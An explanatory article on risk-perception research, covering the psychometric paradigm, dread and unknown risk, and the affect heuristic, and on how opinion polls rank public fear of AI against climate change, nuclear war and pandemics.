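# How dread, novelty and familiarity shape public ranking of AI risk against climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

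## How psychologists measure perceived risk

Psychologists who study risk perception examine how people judge hazards, which are activities, technologies or events that can cause harm. A hazard's perceived risk is how risky people say it is, which can differ greatly from the harm that statisticians count or engineers estimate. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that death tolls explain only part of these judgments. People also respond to how dreadful a hazard seems, whether anyone can control it, and how new and poorly understood it is.

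Pollsters now ask the public to compare artificial intelligence (AI) with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Meanwhile, governments are deciding how far to go with AI safety measures, which are rules meant to reduce serious harm from AI, such as mandatory testing, safety standards, liability, or a slowdown or pause in development. The older research on perceived risk matters to both because its founders wanted to predict which new technologies people would fear and which they would want the state to restrain.

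The best-known exhibit in that research is a ranking of 30 activities and technologies, which the psychologist Paul Slovic printed in *Perception of risk* (1987), a review article in the journal *Science*. Four groups of Americans had judged how risky each item was: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their spouses, college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional club), and risk experts. Some of the ranks, with 1 as the most risky of the 30:

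| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth, between railroads and food colouring. The experts ranked X-rays higher than the League members and students did, even though X-rays and reactors both expose people to radiation. Lay people also disagreed among themselves, since the Active Club ranked nuclear power only eighth.

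Ignorance of the death tolls explains some of this, though less than one might guess. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reported that students and League members who estimated the yearly deaths from dozens of causes could usually tell the common causes from the rare ones. They also made large errors, such as thinking that accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 15 times as many. But *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by the same three psychologists, reported that lay people's ratings of "risk" differ even from their own estimates of annual deaths. Lay people mean more by the word than the number of deaths, and the psychologists set out to find what else.

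### Reading the records, or asking people

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer the policy question of the time, "How safe is safe enough?", without surveying people. His method is called revealed preference. Starr assumed that society had already reached, through trial, error and correction, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, an analyst can estimate that balance from historical records by comparing each activity's death rate with the monetary value of its benefits.

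Starr concluded that the risk people accept seemed to grow with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as deadly and still be accepted. He also concluded that people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

Starr's results proved fragile when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. The chosen activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a cube. The imposed ones fitted about a sixth power, but on only three data points, because Otway and Cohen had dropped a fourth that Starr had placed arbitrarily. Part of the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the basic pay that a worker in a safe job would also earn, the curve became nearly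 a straight line. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but another reasonable method gave at most $100. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had included proper caveats, which readers had tended to leave out.

They also objected that accident records measure the actual level of risk, whereas people accept or refuse a technology according to the risk they perceive with the information they have at the time. Better accident data would not resolve this objection, because fatality counts do not record perceived risk.

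Such doubts led Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues to ask people directly in 1978. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters judged the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, and the level of risk they would accept from each. They also rated every item on nine attributes: whether exposure is voluntary, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, whether people can control it, whether it is old or new, whether it kills many people at a time, whether it inspires dread, and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal.

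The respondents considered most current risks too high, which conflicts with the assumption that society has already struck the right balance. They did, however, tolerate more risk where they saw more benefit, as Starr had said. Voluntariness was just one of several characteristics that mattered.

### The psychometric method, step by step

Fischhoff and colleagues used a technique now called the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales, then look for a few dimensions that summarise the ratings.

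*Rating the Risks* describes how the team first asked participants to judge overall risk by ordering the items from least to most risky, giving the least risky a 10, and scaling the others from there. A 12 meant 1.2 times as risky as the least risky item, and a 200 meant 20 times as risky. Participants then rated each item on the nine attributes, using seven-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings across people to give each hazard one mean score per scale.

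What happens next is easiest to see with a small example. The ratings below are invented. Suppose a group has rated four hazards on four scales from 1 to 7, and these are the averages:

| Invented ratings | Dread | Kills many at once | New | Harm hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Large dam | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Food dye | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Nuclear reactor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

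Hazards that score high on dread also score high on killing many people at once, and the correlation between those two scales is .97 (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation). The scales for "new" and "harm hard to see" also correlate at .97. Correlations across the two pairs are close to zero, so knowing that people dread a dam does not help predict whether they think dams are new. Because the four scales contain only about two scales' worth of information, each pair can be averaged, which gives every hazard one coordinate for dread and mass death and another for newness and hidden harm. The bicycle sits at (1.5, 1.5), the dam at (5.5, 1), the food dye at (1, 5.5) and the reactor at (6, 6), one in each corner of a map.

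Factor analysis does the same job when there are too many scales to pair by eye. It treats each average rating as approximately a × D + b × U, where D and U are the hazard's two positions on the map and a and b are the scale's weights. A computer finds the positions and weights that best reproduce the ratings, then rotates the axes so that each scale lines up as closely as possible with one of them. Researchers use their own judgement to choose which scales to include and to name the axes.

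The scales researchers choose can prompt concerns that people would not raise themselves. Threat to future generations mattered in the factor studies, but Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that respondents never mentioned it when other researchers asked open-ended questions about industrial plants.

When ratings are averaged across people, a correlation across hazards shows that the hazards people dread more are, on average, the ones they call riskier, but not that the people who dread a particular hazard more are the ones who call it riskier. Slovic and colleagues tested both relationships using ratings from 95 lay people. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated .68 with dread. Across people, one hazard at a time, the average correlation was .19. Part of the gap arises because averaging cancels out individuals' careless answers, and because people disagree too little about some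 hazards, such as bicycles, for any correlation to show. Still, most polls about AI compare people's answers about one hazard, so the correlation across people is the relevant one for interpreting them.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

The team later expanded the exercise to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, producing the map that Slovic made famous in *Perception of risk*. Two dimensions again summarised most of the ratings.

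Dread risk combines dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of harm, in which some people bear the danger and others benefit. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest on it. Unknown risk combines novelty, invisibility, delayed harm and poor understanding by the public or by science. Chemical technologies score especially high on it. Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are high on both. Nerve gas is dreaded but well understood, water chlorination is poorly understood but not much dreaded, and bicycles and power mowers are low on both. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed, but it has had much less influence on later work. Researchers have since both replicated and disputed the two-dimensional model.

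In the nine-attribute study, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale, while respondents rated X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar and less catastrophic. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues suggested that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons might explain why people dread it but are largely unconcerned about X-rays.

When asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more, according to *Rating the Risks*. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year, though a later official review found the study's error margins too narrow. This expectation of disaster explains much of the gap between nuclear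 power's place in the lay rankings and its small annual death toll.

The higher a hazard's dread risk on the map, the higher its perceived risk, and the more people wanted that risk reduced and strictly regulated. Slovic and colleagues called dread the most important dimension for predicting these responses. Experts' risk ratings, by contrast, followed annual fatalities so closely for the 25 activities with usable death estimates that the team concluded experts treated the two as the same thing. None of the nine attributes was related to the experts' ratings.

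### Accidents as signals

The map also helped with a problem in safety planning, which was how to compare one accident that kills N people with N accidents that kill one each. A common formula set the social cost of an accident at N raised to some power greater than 1, so that a single large disaster counted for more than the same deaths spread over many accidents. But when N is 1, the formula gives a social cost of 1 whatever the power, so it treats all accidents with a single victim as equal.

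Slovic and colleagues thought that people read some accidents as warnings. They asked 21 women to judge ten hypothetical mishaps. Some had an ordinary cause, such as a bus skidding on ice and killing 27 people. Others suggested that something was wrong with a whole class of things, such as a steering failure in a new model of car that kills three people, or a partial reactor meltdown that kills one but causes no radioactive release outside the plant. The women expected to feel more grief when more people died. Their other judgments, including how worried they would be, how many people should hear of the mishap and how much money should go into preventing another, depended on how much the accident revealed about the hazard, and the number of deaths made no difference.

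In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning to society. This rating, called signal potential, correlated .58 with dread risk, .71 with unknown risk, and .92 with the two dimensions of the map combined. The combined figure is what one would expect if the dimensions contribute independently, since the squares of .58 and .71 add up to .84, whose square root is .92. A signal event is an accident whose social effect far exceeds its direct harm because people read it as a warning of worse. The samples were small and the accidents imaginary, but .92 is a very strong correlation for survey data, even allowing for the fact that averaging ratings tends to raise correlations.

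### The affect heuristic

Slovic's later work gave feelings such as dread a larger role. Risk and benefit tend to go together in the world, because societies rarely keep a technology that is dangerous and useless, yet people tend to see beneficial things as safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgements from one overall good or bad feeling about a thing. If that is right, people in a hurry should rely on the feeling more. The team had 54 psychology students in Australia rate 23 items, giving half the students about five seconds per rating. Across students, risk and benefit correlated at −.37 on average under time pressure and −.12 without it, and the link was more strongly negative for 19 of the 23 items. In a second experiment, information that changed how people judged the risk or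 benefit of an item such as nuclear power also shifted their judgement of the other. For example, people who were told that the benefits were high rated the risks lower. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment and found the same pattern, except that stressing low benefits did not change perceived risk.

### What the paradigm predicts about AI

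Neither the set of 30 hazards nor the set of 81 included AI, so applying the paradigm to it means extrapolating from people's ratings of other hazards. Four predictions seem fair, but the original data support some much better than others.

AI should score high on both unknown risk and dread risk. It is new, its harms can be hard to observe, and its developers disagree about what it will do, all of which count toward unknown risk. Warnings about catastrophe and loss of control count toward dread risk. But "AI" may not be a single hazard. Nuclear reactors and X-rays both involve radiation yet sit far apart on the map, and a chatbot that someone chooses to open may sit just as far from an autonomous weapon. Nuclear weapons are at the extreme of dread risk, and dread affects perceived risk far more than novelty does, so the paradigm gives no reason to expect AI to outrank nuclear war merely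 because it is newer.

The idea that familiarity should lower fear of AI has the weakest support in the original data, though it is probably the most popular reading of the research. The questionnaire's familiarity scale measured whether a risk is old or new, not how much people know about it or how often they use it. Across the 30 hazards, familiarity in this sense correlated .05 with perceived risk, and the average correlation within single hazards was −.09, both close to zero. Motor vehicles, handguns and smoking are all familiar, yet they ranked near the top of every lay list. Controllability also had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−.07), although it belongs to dread risk on the larger map. The affect heuristic offers a better argument for the prediction, because if people who use AI come to like it, they should judge it both more useful and less dangerous. But then liking,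 rather than familiarity, would lower the fear, and someone whose experience of AI is bad should become more afraid.

Dread should raise the demand for strict rules, and the evidence for this is good. Across hazards, perceived risk correlated .81 with the desire to see a risk reduced. Across people rating the same hazard, the correlation averaged .43, by far the strongest relationship that remained when the analysis moved from hazards to individuals, and for nuclear power it was .58. Respondents said whether a hazard called for serious action, such as legislation. They did not have to give up a benefit in exchange for the rules or choose between this hazard and others competing for a legislator's time, so the finding concerns what people would like to happen and may be of little use in predicting how they vote.

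An AI mishap with few victims could have large political effects. High scores on both dread and unknown risk gave a hazard its signal potential, and unknown risk contributed more. So novelty, which hardly affects how risky people think a technology is, may affect how they react when it fails. Much would depend on what the failure seemed to reveal. People could react to a chatbot's isolated blunder much as the 21 women reacted to the bus accident on ice. A fault that every copy of a widely used system might share is more like the defective steering. Participants in that study wanted the steering accident investigated rather than the bus accident, although it killed three people and the bus accident killed 27. The psychologists had in mind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but changed the prospects of the nuclear industry.

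## Where AI falls on the scales of dread and novelty

The lists of 30 and 81 hazards left out AI, so testing the paradigm's predictions about it requires newer data. The most direct comparison is in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, where political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reported an online survey of 3,000 Americans, run in June and July 2017. The survey covered 100 life-threatening hazards, including every hazard that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and possible catastrophes that Friedman added from the academic literature. AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics were all on the list.

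Friedman avoided rating scales because a respondent with a scale can call everything a top threat. Instead, each respondent made 60 choices between two randomly drawn hazards on a single question, such as which one worried them more. A hazard's score on a question is the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it, so the average score is always 50 percent. Each score is based on about 400 choices, and Friedman designed the survey to estimate scores to within about five percentage points.

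The table gives the scores, with each hazard's rank among the 100 in brackets.

| Which of the two... | AI | Climate change | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worries you more | 30% (90th) | 52% (46th) | 73% (7th) | 60% (23rd) |
| could do more harm in a disastrous year | 25% (97th) | 45% (61st) | 72% (5th) | 65% (22nd) |
| is more likely to get worse | 38% (75th) | 72% (11th) | 61% (31st) | 57% (37th) |
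| killed more Americans last year | 13% (96th) | 24% (89th) | 11% (98th) | 28% (82nd) |
| is more unfair to the people it harms | 26% (93rd) | 40% (78th) | 70% (11th) | 66% (15th) |
| is more the government's responsibility | 39% (69th) | 65% (28th) | 86% (1st) | 69% (19th) |
| should get more federal money | 26% (88th) | 59% (38th) | 66% (21st) | 59% (37th) |

The four hazards tie for last place in the mortality statistics that Friedman used, so actual deaths cannot explain any of the differences between them. Mistakes about deaths cannot explain them either. Respondents judged deaths fairly well, choosing the deadlier hazard 72 percent of the time, and they ranked nuclear war even lower than AI for deaths. But they ranked nuclear war seventh for worry and AI ninetieth.

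The survey had no scale for dread or novelty, but worry and the potential for a disastrous year come close to dread. AI scored far lower on both than the paradigm predicts. It scored no higher than bicycle accidents or choking for the harm it might do in a disastrous year. Respondents also did not expect it to grow much more dangerous, because it lost 62 percent of its comparisons on which hazard was more likely to get worse.

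Novelty on its own seems to have mostly produced indifference, and people seem to have needed some picture of the harm before they could fear it. Nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments, which ranked near AI and were also new technologies with no record of killing people, came 97th and 98th for worry. Cyberattacks came 19th for worry and third among risks seen as getting worse, so Americans in 2017 did worry about dangers that come through computers. Nuclear meltdowns, which people knew from past accidents, came 29th for worry. The survey can't confirm this explanation because it made people choose between items. Someone with no idea what a physics experiment might do would probably pick the other item, and that answer would look the same as a considered judgment that physics experiments are safe.

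Friedman also tested which judgments went with a high priority for federal spending. One of Friedman's models uses three of the scores, written here as fractions:

priority = −0.066 + 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × government responsibility

The harm score compares hazards by how much harm they did last year, and AI scored 0.17. The formula predicts a priority score for AI of −0.066 + 0.049 + 0.125 + 0.144, or about 0.25, close to its actual score of 0.26. It predicts 0.63 for nuclear war (actual 0.66) and 0.59 for pandemics (actual 0.59), but only 0.47 for climate change (actual 0.59). Much of that gap closes in Friedman's larger model, which also includes the expectation that a hazard will get worse. Climate change ranked 11th on that measure.

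In the larger model, neither worry nor disaster potential had a statistically clear link to spending priority. Dread may still matter, because judgments of unfairness may partly reflect it. When respondents explained why a hazard was unfair to its victims, they tended to mention lack of control over exposure, deliberate harm, and extreme pain and suffering, and lack of control is part of dread risk. Friedman stresses that these are correlations, and they hold across hazards, so persuading people that AI is unfair to its victims would not necessarily move it up the list.

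The survey took place five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is best read as a baseline. It shows what Americans thought of AI when few had knowingly used it and "artificial intelligence" was an unfamiliar phrase in a list of a hundred hazards.

### A thousand hazards, rated weeks before ChatGPT

The largest psychometric data set that includes AI, the Basel Risk Norms, also narrowly predates ChatGPT. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the norms, which contain ratings of 1,004 hazards. Data collection ended on 10 October 2022.

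Researchers built the list from ordinary vocabulary. They started with 10,351 nouns and verbs, asked people to vote on whether each word could be understood as a risk, and used software to measure how close its meaning was to hazards in earlier studies. They kept the words that got enough votes from people and software. The list mixes technologies such as AI and nuclear energy with many items that engineers would not normally include in a safety review.

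A group of 1,506 people then rated how risky or safe the hazards were on a scale from −100 to 100, with each person rating 100 of them. A separate group of 2,360 people rated 20 hazards each on the nine attributes from the 1978 study, using seven-point scales. Each hazard received about 150 risk ratings and about 47 ratings on each attribute.

The nine attributes explained 81.8 percent of the variance in the average risk ratings. The test was demanding because the team repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the hazards and then predicted the remaining tenth. The attributes, chosen in the 1970s, therefore still predict ratings for hazards the model has never seen, which is some reason to trust them with new technologies. The article gives no separate scores for AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, so it does not show where AI stood that October.

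The results of Hussain and colleagues cast doubt on the two-dimensional map of dread and unknown risk. The first two dimensions summarising their nine attributes accounted for almost 80 percent of the variance, much as in the older studies. But most of this came from the first, which combined dread with fatal consequences and correlated .82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the old "unknown risk". Some of the attributes that should have defined it, including newness and how well the people exposed know the risk, were at least as closely related to the first dimension.

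On the original map, a hazard could be unfamiliar without being dreaded, which is why the map had two axes. Across a thousand hazards, much of this independence disappears. The choice of items probably matters. A list of 30 activities and technologies can include food colouring and spray cans, whose novelty stands out, while a list drawn from the dictionary is full of hazards that people have always known. Whatever the reason, describing AI as "high on unknown risk" assumes a separate axis that is much weaker on some lists than on others.

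The wording of the questions also limits what they could reveal about AI. The Basel item on controllability is about whether the person exposed to a risk can control it. That suits skiing, but much of the argument about AI is over whether companies or governments can control it, and someone could reasonably say yes to one question and no to the other. Raters also saw only one or two words for each risk, so "artificial intelligence" had to cover everything from a spam filter to an autonomous weapon.

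Hussain and colleagues then looked for what the nine attributes had missed. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, which a computer derives from patterns in how people use words. One set came from free associations, where people see a word and give the first words that come to mind. This set alone explained 74.9 percent of the variance in perceived risk. Adding it to the nine attributes raised the variance explained from 81.8 to 91.0 percent.

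The nine attributes captured only part of the emotional tone of words and almost nothing of how common and familiar they are. Emotional qualities such as fear and disgust had an average correlation of .40 with perceived risk, which fell by .25 after accounting for the attributes. For measures of how common a word is and how early in life people learn it, the correlation started at .26 and fell by only .03. So the familiarity of a word differs from the age of a hazard, which the original "new or old" scale records. The article reports only the strength of these correlations, not their direction, so it is unclear whether a phrase tends to sound safer or more dangerous once it becomes a household word, as "AI" since has.

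### Nuclear power grew older and stayed frightening

Nobody can yet observe how people rate AI after decades of living with it, but researchers can for nuclear power. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 activities and technologies, which did not include AI. Their paper, *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), analysed answers from 75 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

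The order of perceived risk changed little between the 1970s and 2013, with a correlation of .83, even though the original participants all came through the League of Women Voters. But nuclear power moved a long way on the map. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dimensions. By 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, though participants still gave it the highest ratings for dread, involuntary exposure, lack of personal control and the chance that a mishap would be fatal. It ranked second in perceived risk, behind handguns.

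People came to see the danger of nuclear power as better understood, but not as small. This precedent gives reason to doubt the common hope that fear of AI will fade as the technology ages. The participants also rated nuclear power as the newest of the 30 risks, more than half a century after the first commercial plants opened. How new a hazard seems evidently doesn't depend very closely on its age, so AI could seem new for a long time.

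The 2013 ratings also help explain AI's low position in Friedman's survey. When Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted perceived risk from the two dimensions, one step up the dread dimension added 4.4 points to a hazard's perceived risk and one step up the unknown dimension subtracted 4.5, on a scale where the hazards ran from 17 to 77. People gave their highest risk ratings to things whose dangers they thought everyone knew, such as handguns and smoking. On this pattern, people should worry fairly little about a technology whose risks are unknown but not dreaded.

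A second calculation from the same data seems to contradict the first. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine attributes into one model, each point towards "new" added 14.4 points of perceived risk. Each point towards "controllable" added 14.7, although the idea of dread risk implies that controllable hazards should seem less risky. The cause is overlap between the attributes. Newness correlated at −.86 with how well the people exposed know a risk, on scales where low scores mean new and well known. New risks were nearly always poorly known, so the model's estimate for newness depends on the few hazards that are new but well known, or old but poorly known. With 30 hazards and nine overlapping attributes, these estimates can be large and statistically significant but useless for a hazard outside the set, so applying the newness coefficient to AI will give an unreliable answer.

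The replication also weakens one of the better-supported predictions about AI, that higher perceived risk goes with more demand for restrictions. In 1978, participants tended to want the hazards they thought riskiest made safer, with correlations of .66 and .75 in the study's two groups. In 2013 the correlations were .19 and .25, and neither was statistically significant. Participants gave handguns the highest perceived risk and on average judged that level about acceptable. With only 30 hazards, a measured correlation of .25 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to above .5, so the relationship may have weakened rather than disappeared. Still, a public that rates AI as very risky may not want it restricted.

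### Why a model of averages can fail for a person

Both the Basel study and the 2013 replication report that nine attributes explain about 82 percent of the variance in perceived risk. This figure refers to averages, so psychologists cannot use it to predict how risky a particular person will find AI.

The average risk ratings in the 2013 data hide a lot of disagreement. Fox-Glassman and Weber used Kendall's W to measure agreement among the 33 people who rated risk. W runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and theirs was .37. For *m* people, the average correlation between two people's rankings is (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1), which here is (33 × .37 − 1) / 32, or about .35. Participants agreed only modestly with one another, yet the nine attributes predicted their combined judgment very well.

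The Basel figures allow a rough estimate of what this means for individuals. Hussain and colleagues reported a reliability of .995 for the average risk ratings, meaning that a fresh group of raters would produce almost identical averages. With 150 raters per hazard, the standard formula for working back to a single rater gives

.995 / (150 − 149 × .995) ≈ .57

About 57 percent of the variance in single ratings therefore comes from differences between hazards, and the other 43 percent from people departing from the average. If the attributes explain 82 percent of the differences between hazards, they explain about .82 × .57, or 47 percent, of the variance in single ratings across the whole list. That share is still fairly large because the list includes both harmless and deadly hazards, and most people can tell them apart.

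A model built on average attributes explains none of the differences between people's opinions about AI alone, because it makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose AI's average rating is 20 and three people rate it −30, 20 and 70. The model would predict a rating near 20 for all three.

Dread can correlate with perceived risk across hazards but not across people, as this invented example shows. Four people rate three hazards for dread and risk from 1 to 7, and each cell gives the dread rating first.

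| Invented ratings (dread, risk) | Bicycle | Large dam | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Ben | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Cara | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Dev | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| **Average** | **2, 2** | **4, 4** | **6, 6** |

Across the three averages, dread and perceived risk have a correlation of 1, but within any single column the correlation is 0. Ben and Cara feel very differently about reactors, but knowing which of them dreads reactors more does not help in guessing which of them thinks reactors are riskier.

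Slovic and colleagues found that dread and perceived risk had a correlation of .68 across hazards and an average correlation of .19 across people. Dread therefore explained about 46 percent of the variance in perceived risk across hazards and about 4 percent across people.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg based his long-running criticism of the psychometric paradigm on this gap, arguing that averaging had made its account of risk perception look far more powerful than it is. The criticism is right about individuals. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede much of it, acknowledging that aggregate data lose detail and probably exaggerate how consistent each person's judgments are, but they argue that a broad look at many hazards is still valuable. That defence works for comparing hazards, such as asking whether a society will fear AI more than pandemics, but not for predicting which voters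 will support a pause in AI development, since those voters are all judging the same hazard.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports how people in Germany judged scenarios for AI's future. Across the scenarios, perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the variance in how people valued them. This figure compares scenarios rather than people, so it doesn't show how well perceived risk and benefit predict an individual's view. It is also less surprising than it looks, because overall value is close to a summary of risk and benefit. If people derive all three judgments from one good or bad feeling, as the affect heuristic proposes, the judgments will agree for almost any scenario.

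The study does measure benefit, which Friedman's survey and the Basel norms leave out. Nuclear war and pandemics have no benefits, and few people would look for any in climate change, but people may want AI for its uses while fearing its dangers. Someone who says that AI worries them less than a pandemic may think AI is unlikely to do much harm, or may think it is quite dangerous but worth having anyway. A ranking by risk alone records the same answer for both.

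## Polls that rank AI against climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

Friedman's 2017 survey put AI near the bottom of a hundred hazards. Other polls have since placed it anywhere from last to third. Opinion about AI changed a good deal over those years, but pollsters also asked different questions. Some asked what could wipe out humanity, and others asked what people personally fear. Some left a blank space for the answer, while one gave a list of 67 fears.

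Polls about extinction risk, the chance that a threat kills all humans, are among those that rank AI lowest. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that runs opinion surveys, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. That year the polling company YouGov let people in Britain choose up to three causes from a list. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down three causes in their own words.

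Other polls ask about harm more generally. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, had Americans rate 15 global risks, and *Appendix B* of its report prints the questions and answers. In August 2024 The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in five countries, which its *Existential threats* summarises. Chapman University in California has measured Americans' fears almost every year since 2014. Chapman's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) gives the share of people who said they were afraid or very afraid of each item. The 2025 survey sampled 1,015 adults, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025), and the 2026 survey sampled 1,221, according to the Japanese news site カラパイア, in *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026).

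| Poll | Country and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | US, 573 to 666 people for each threat shown here | How large would the negative impact be? | "Severe" or "catastrophic": weapons of mass destruction 69%, infectious disease 53%, failure to address climate change 43%, AI 35% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US, 2,444 adults | Pick the one most likely cause of human extinction | Nuclear war 42%, pandemic 8%, AI 4% |
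| YouGov, 2023 | Britain | Pick up to three likely causes of extinction | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 38%, pandemics 29%, AI 17% |
| Elsey and Moss, 2024 | Britain, 1,452 adults | Write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years | Climate change 58%, nuclear and similar weapons 42%, pandemics 37%, AI 9% |
| The Elders, 2024 | US, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, 10,659 people | Is this a significant threat? | Climate change 76%, pandemics 71%, AI 60% |
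| Chapman University, 2025 | US, 1,015 adults | How afraid are you of this? | Russia using nuclear weapons 53.7%, AI replacing workers 49.2%, climate change in general 48.8%, new pandemic 45.2%, climate change where I live 41.5% |
| Chapman University, 2026 | US, 1,221 adults | How afraid are you of this? | AI harming politics 51.9% (3rd), AI hurting the economy 49.7% (7th), climate change outside the top ten |

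### The likeliest cause of human extinction

In a Rethink Priorities survey, 4 percent of Americans ranked AI ahead of nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and pandemics as the most likely cause of human extinction. In the same survey, 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Shortly before, YouGov had asked Americans to rate each threat separately, with no time limit, and 44 percent called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely.

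A single pick throws away everything below a person's first choice, which can do odd things to a ranking. Suppose 100 people have fixed opinions about four threats. Fifty of them rank nuclear war first, then AI, climate change and a pandemic. Forty rank climate change first, then AI, nuclear war and a pandemic. The last ten rank a pandemic first, then nuclear war, climate change and AI. The pollster's choice of format then produces these totals:

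| Invented example | One pick each | Two picks each | Three picks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Climate change | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Pandemic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI | 0 | 90 | 90 |

AI comes last, first or third, and nobody has changed their mind.

In the real polls, the format changed AI's percentage a lot but its position very little. When YouGov allowed three picks in Britain, 17 percent chose AI, about four times the share in its American single-pick poll. AI still came only fifth, level with bees dying out and behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. In the American poll it came last of the five named threats. When YouGov had Americans rate every threat separately, AI scored below asteroids but above alien invasion and infertility. Few people seem to have had AI as a close second choice.

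Fewer people named AI when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, as in YouGov's poll. Elsey and Moss, who asked the open question, should have recorded higher percentages than YouGov for every risk, because 1,302 of their 1,452 respondents gave exactly three usable answers, while YouGov's percentages add up to only about two picks per person. Climate change did rise, from 38 percent in YouGov's poll to 58 percent in Elsey and Moss's, but AI fell from 17 to 9 percent. AI's share of all answers fell from roughly 8 or 9 percent to about 3 percent. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that publicises extinction risks, had earlier asked a similar open question, and 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people mentioned AI.

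Elsey and Moss suggested two possible reasons for the fall. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, when it seems plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly. The 2023 American survey offers a little evidence on the second possibility. Rethink Priorities asked people what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, on the theory that someone who hides an embarrassing belief will still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13 percent and the average 18, while 9 percent said they believed it themselves. Some people may have been hiding the belief, but the same gap would appear if respondents overestimated how many others were worried.

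The two British polls also differ on which risk ranks first. YouGov's respondents put nuclear war ahead of climate change, while Elsey and Moss's put climate change ahead of nuclear weapons. Much of this difference comes from how Elsey and Moss sorted the written answers. A language model assigned each answer to one of 20 categories, and people then checked its work. Answers that mentioned nuclear weapons went into one category, and answers that mentioned only "war" went into another. War and weapons of mass destruction together reached 75 percent, ahead of climate change and all other environmental answers, which together reached 65 percent.

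AI's share also depends on how people feel about the other threats. In the 2023 American survey, about 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats chose AI. Republicans were far less likely to choose climate change, and since everyone had to choose something, some of their votes seem to have gone to AI. Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, which surprised them because the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They suspected the same mechanism, since Reform voters seldom mentioned climate change and so had room to name another threat. If that is right, AI's share in such polls would rise whenever people worried less about climate change, even if no one worried more about AI.

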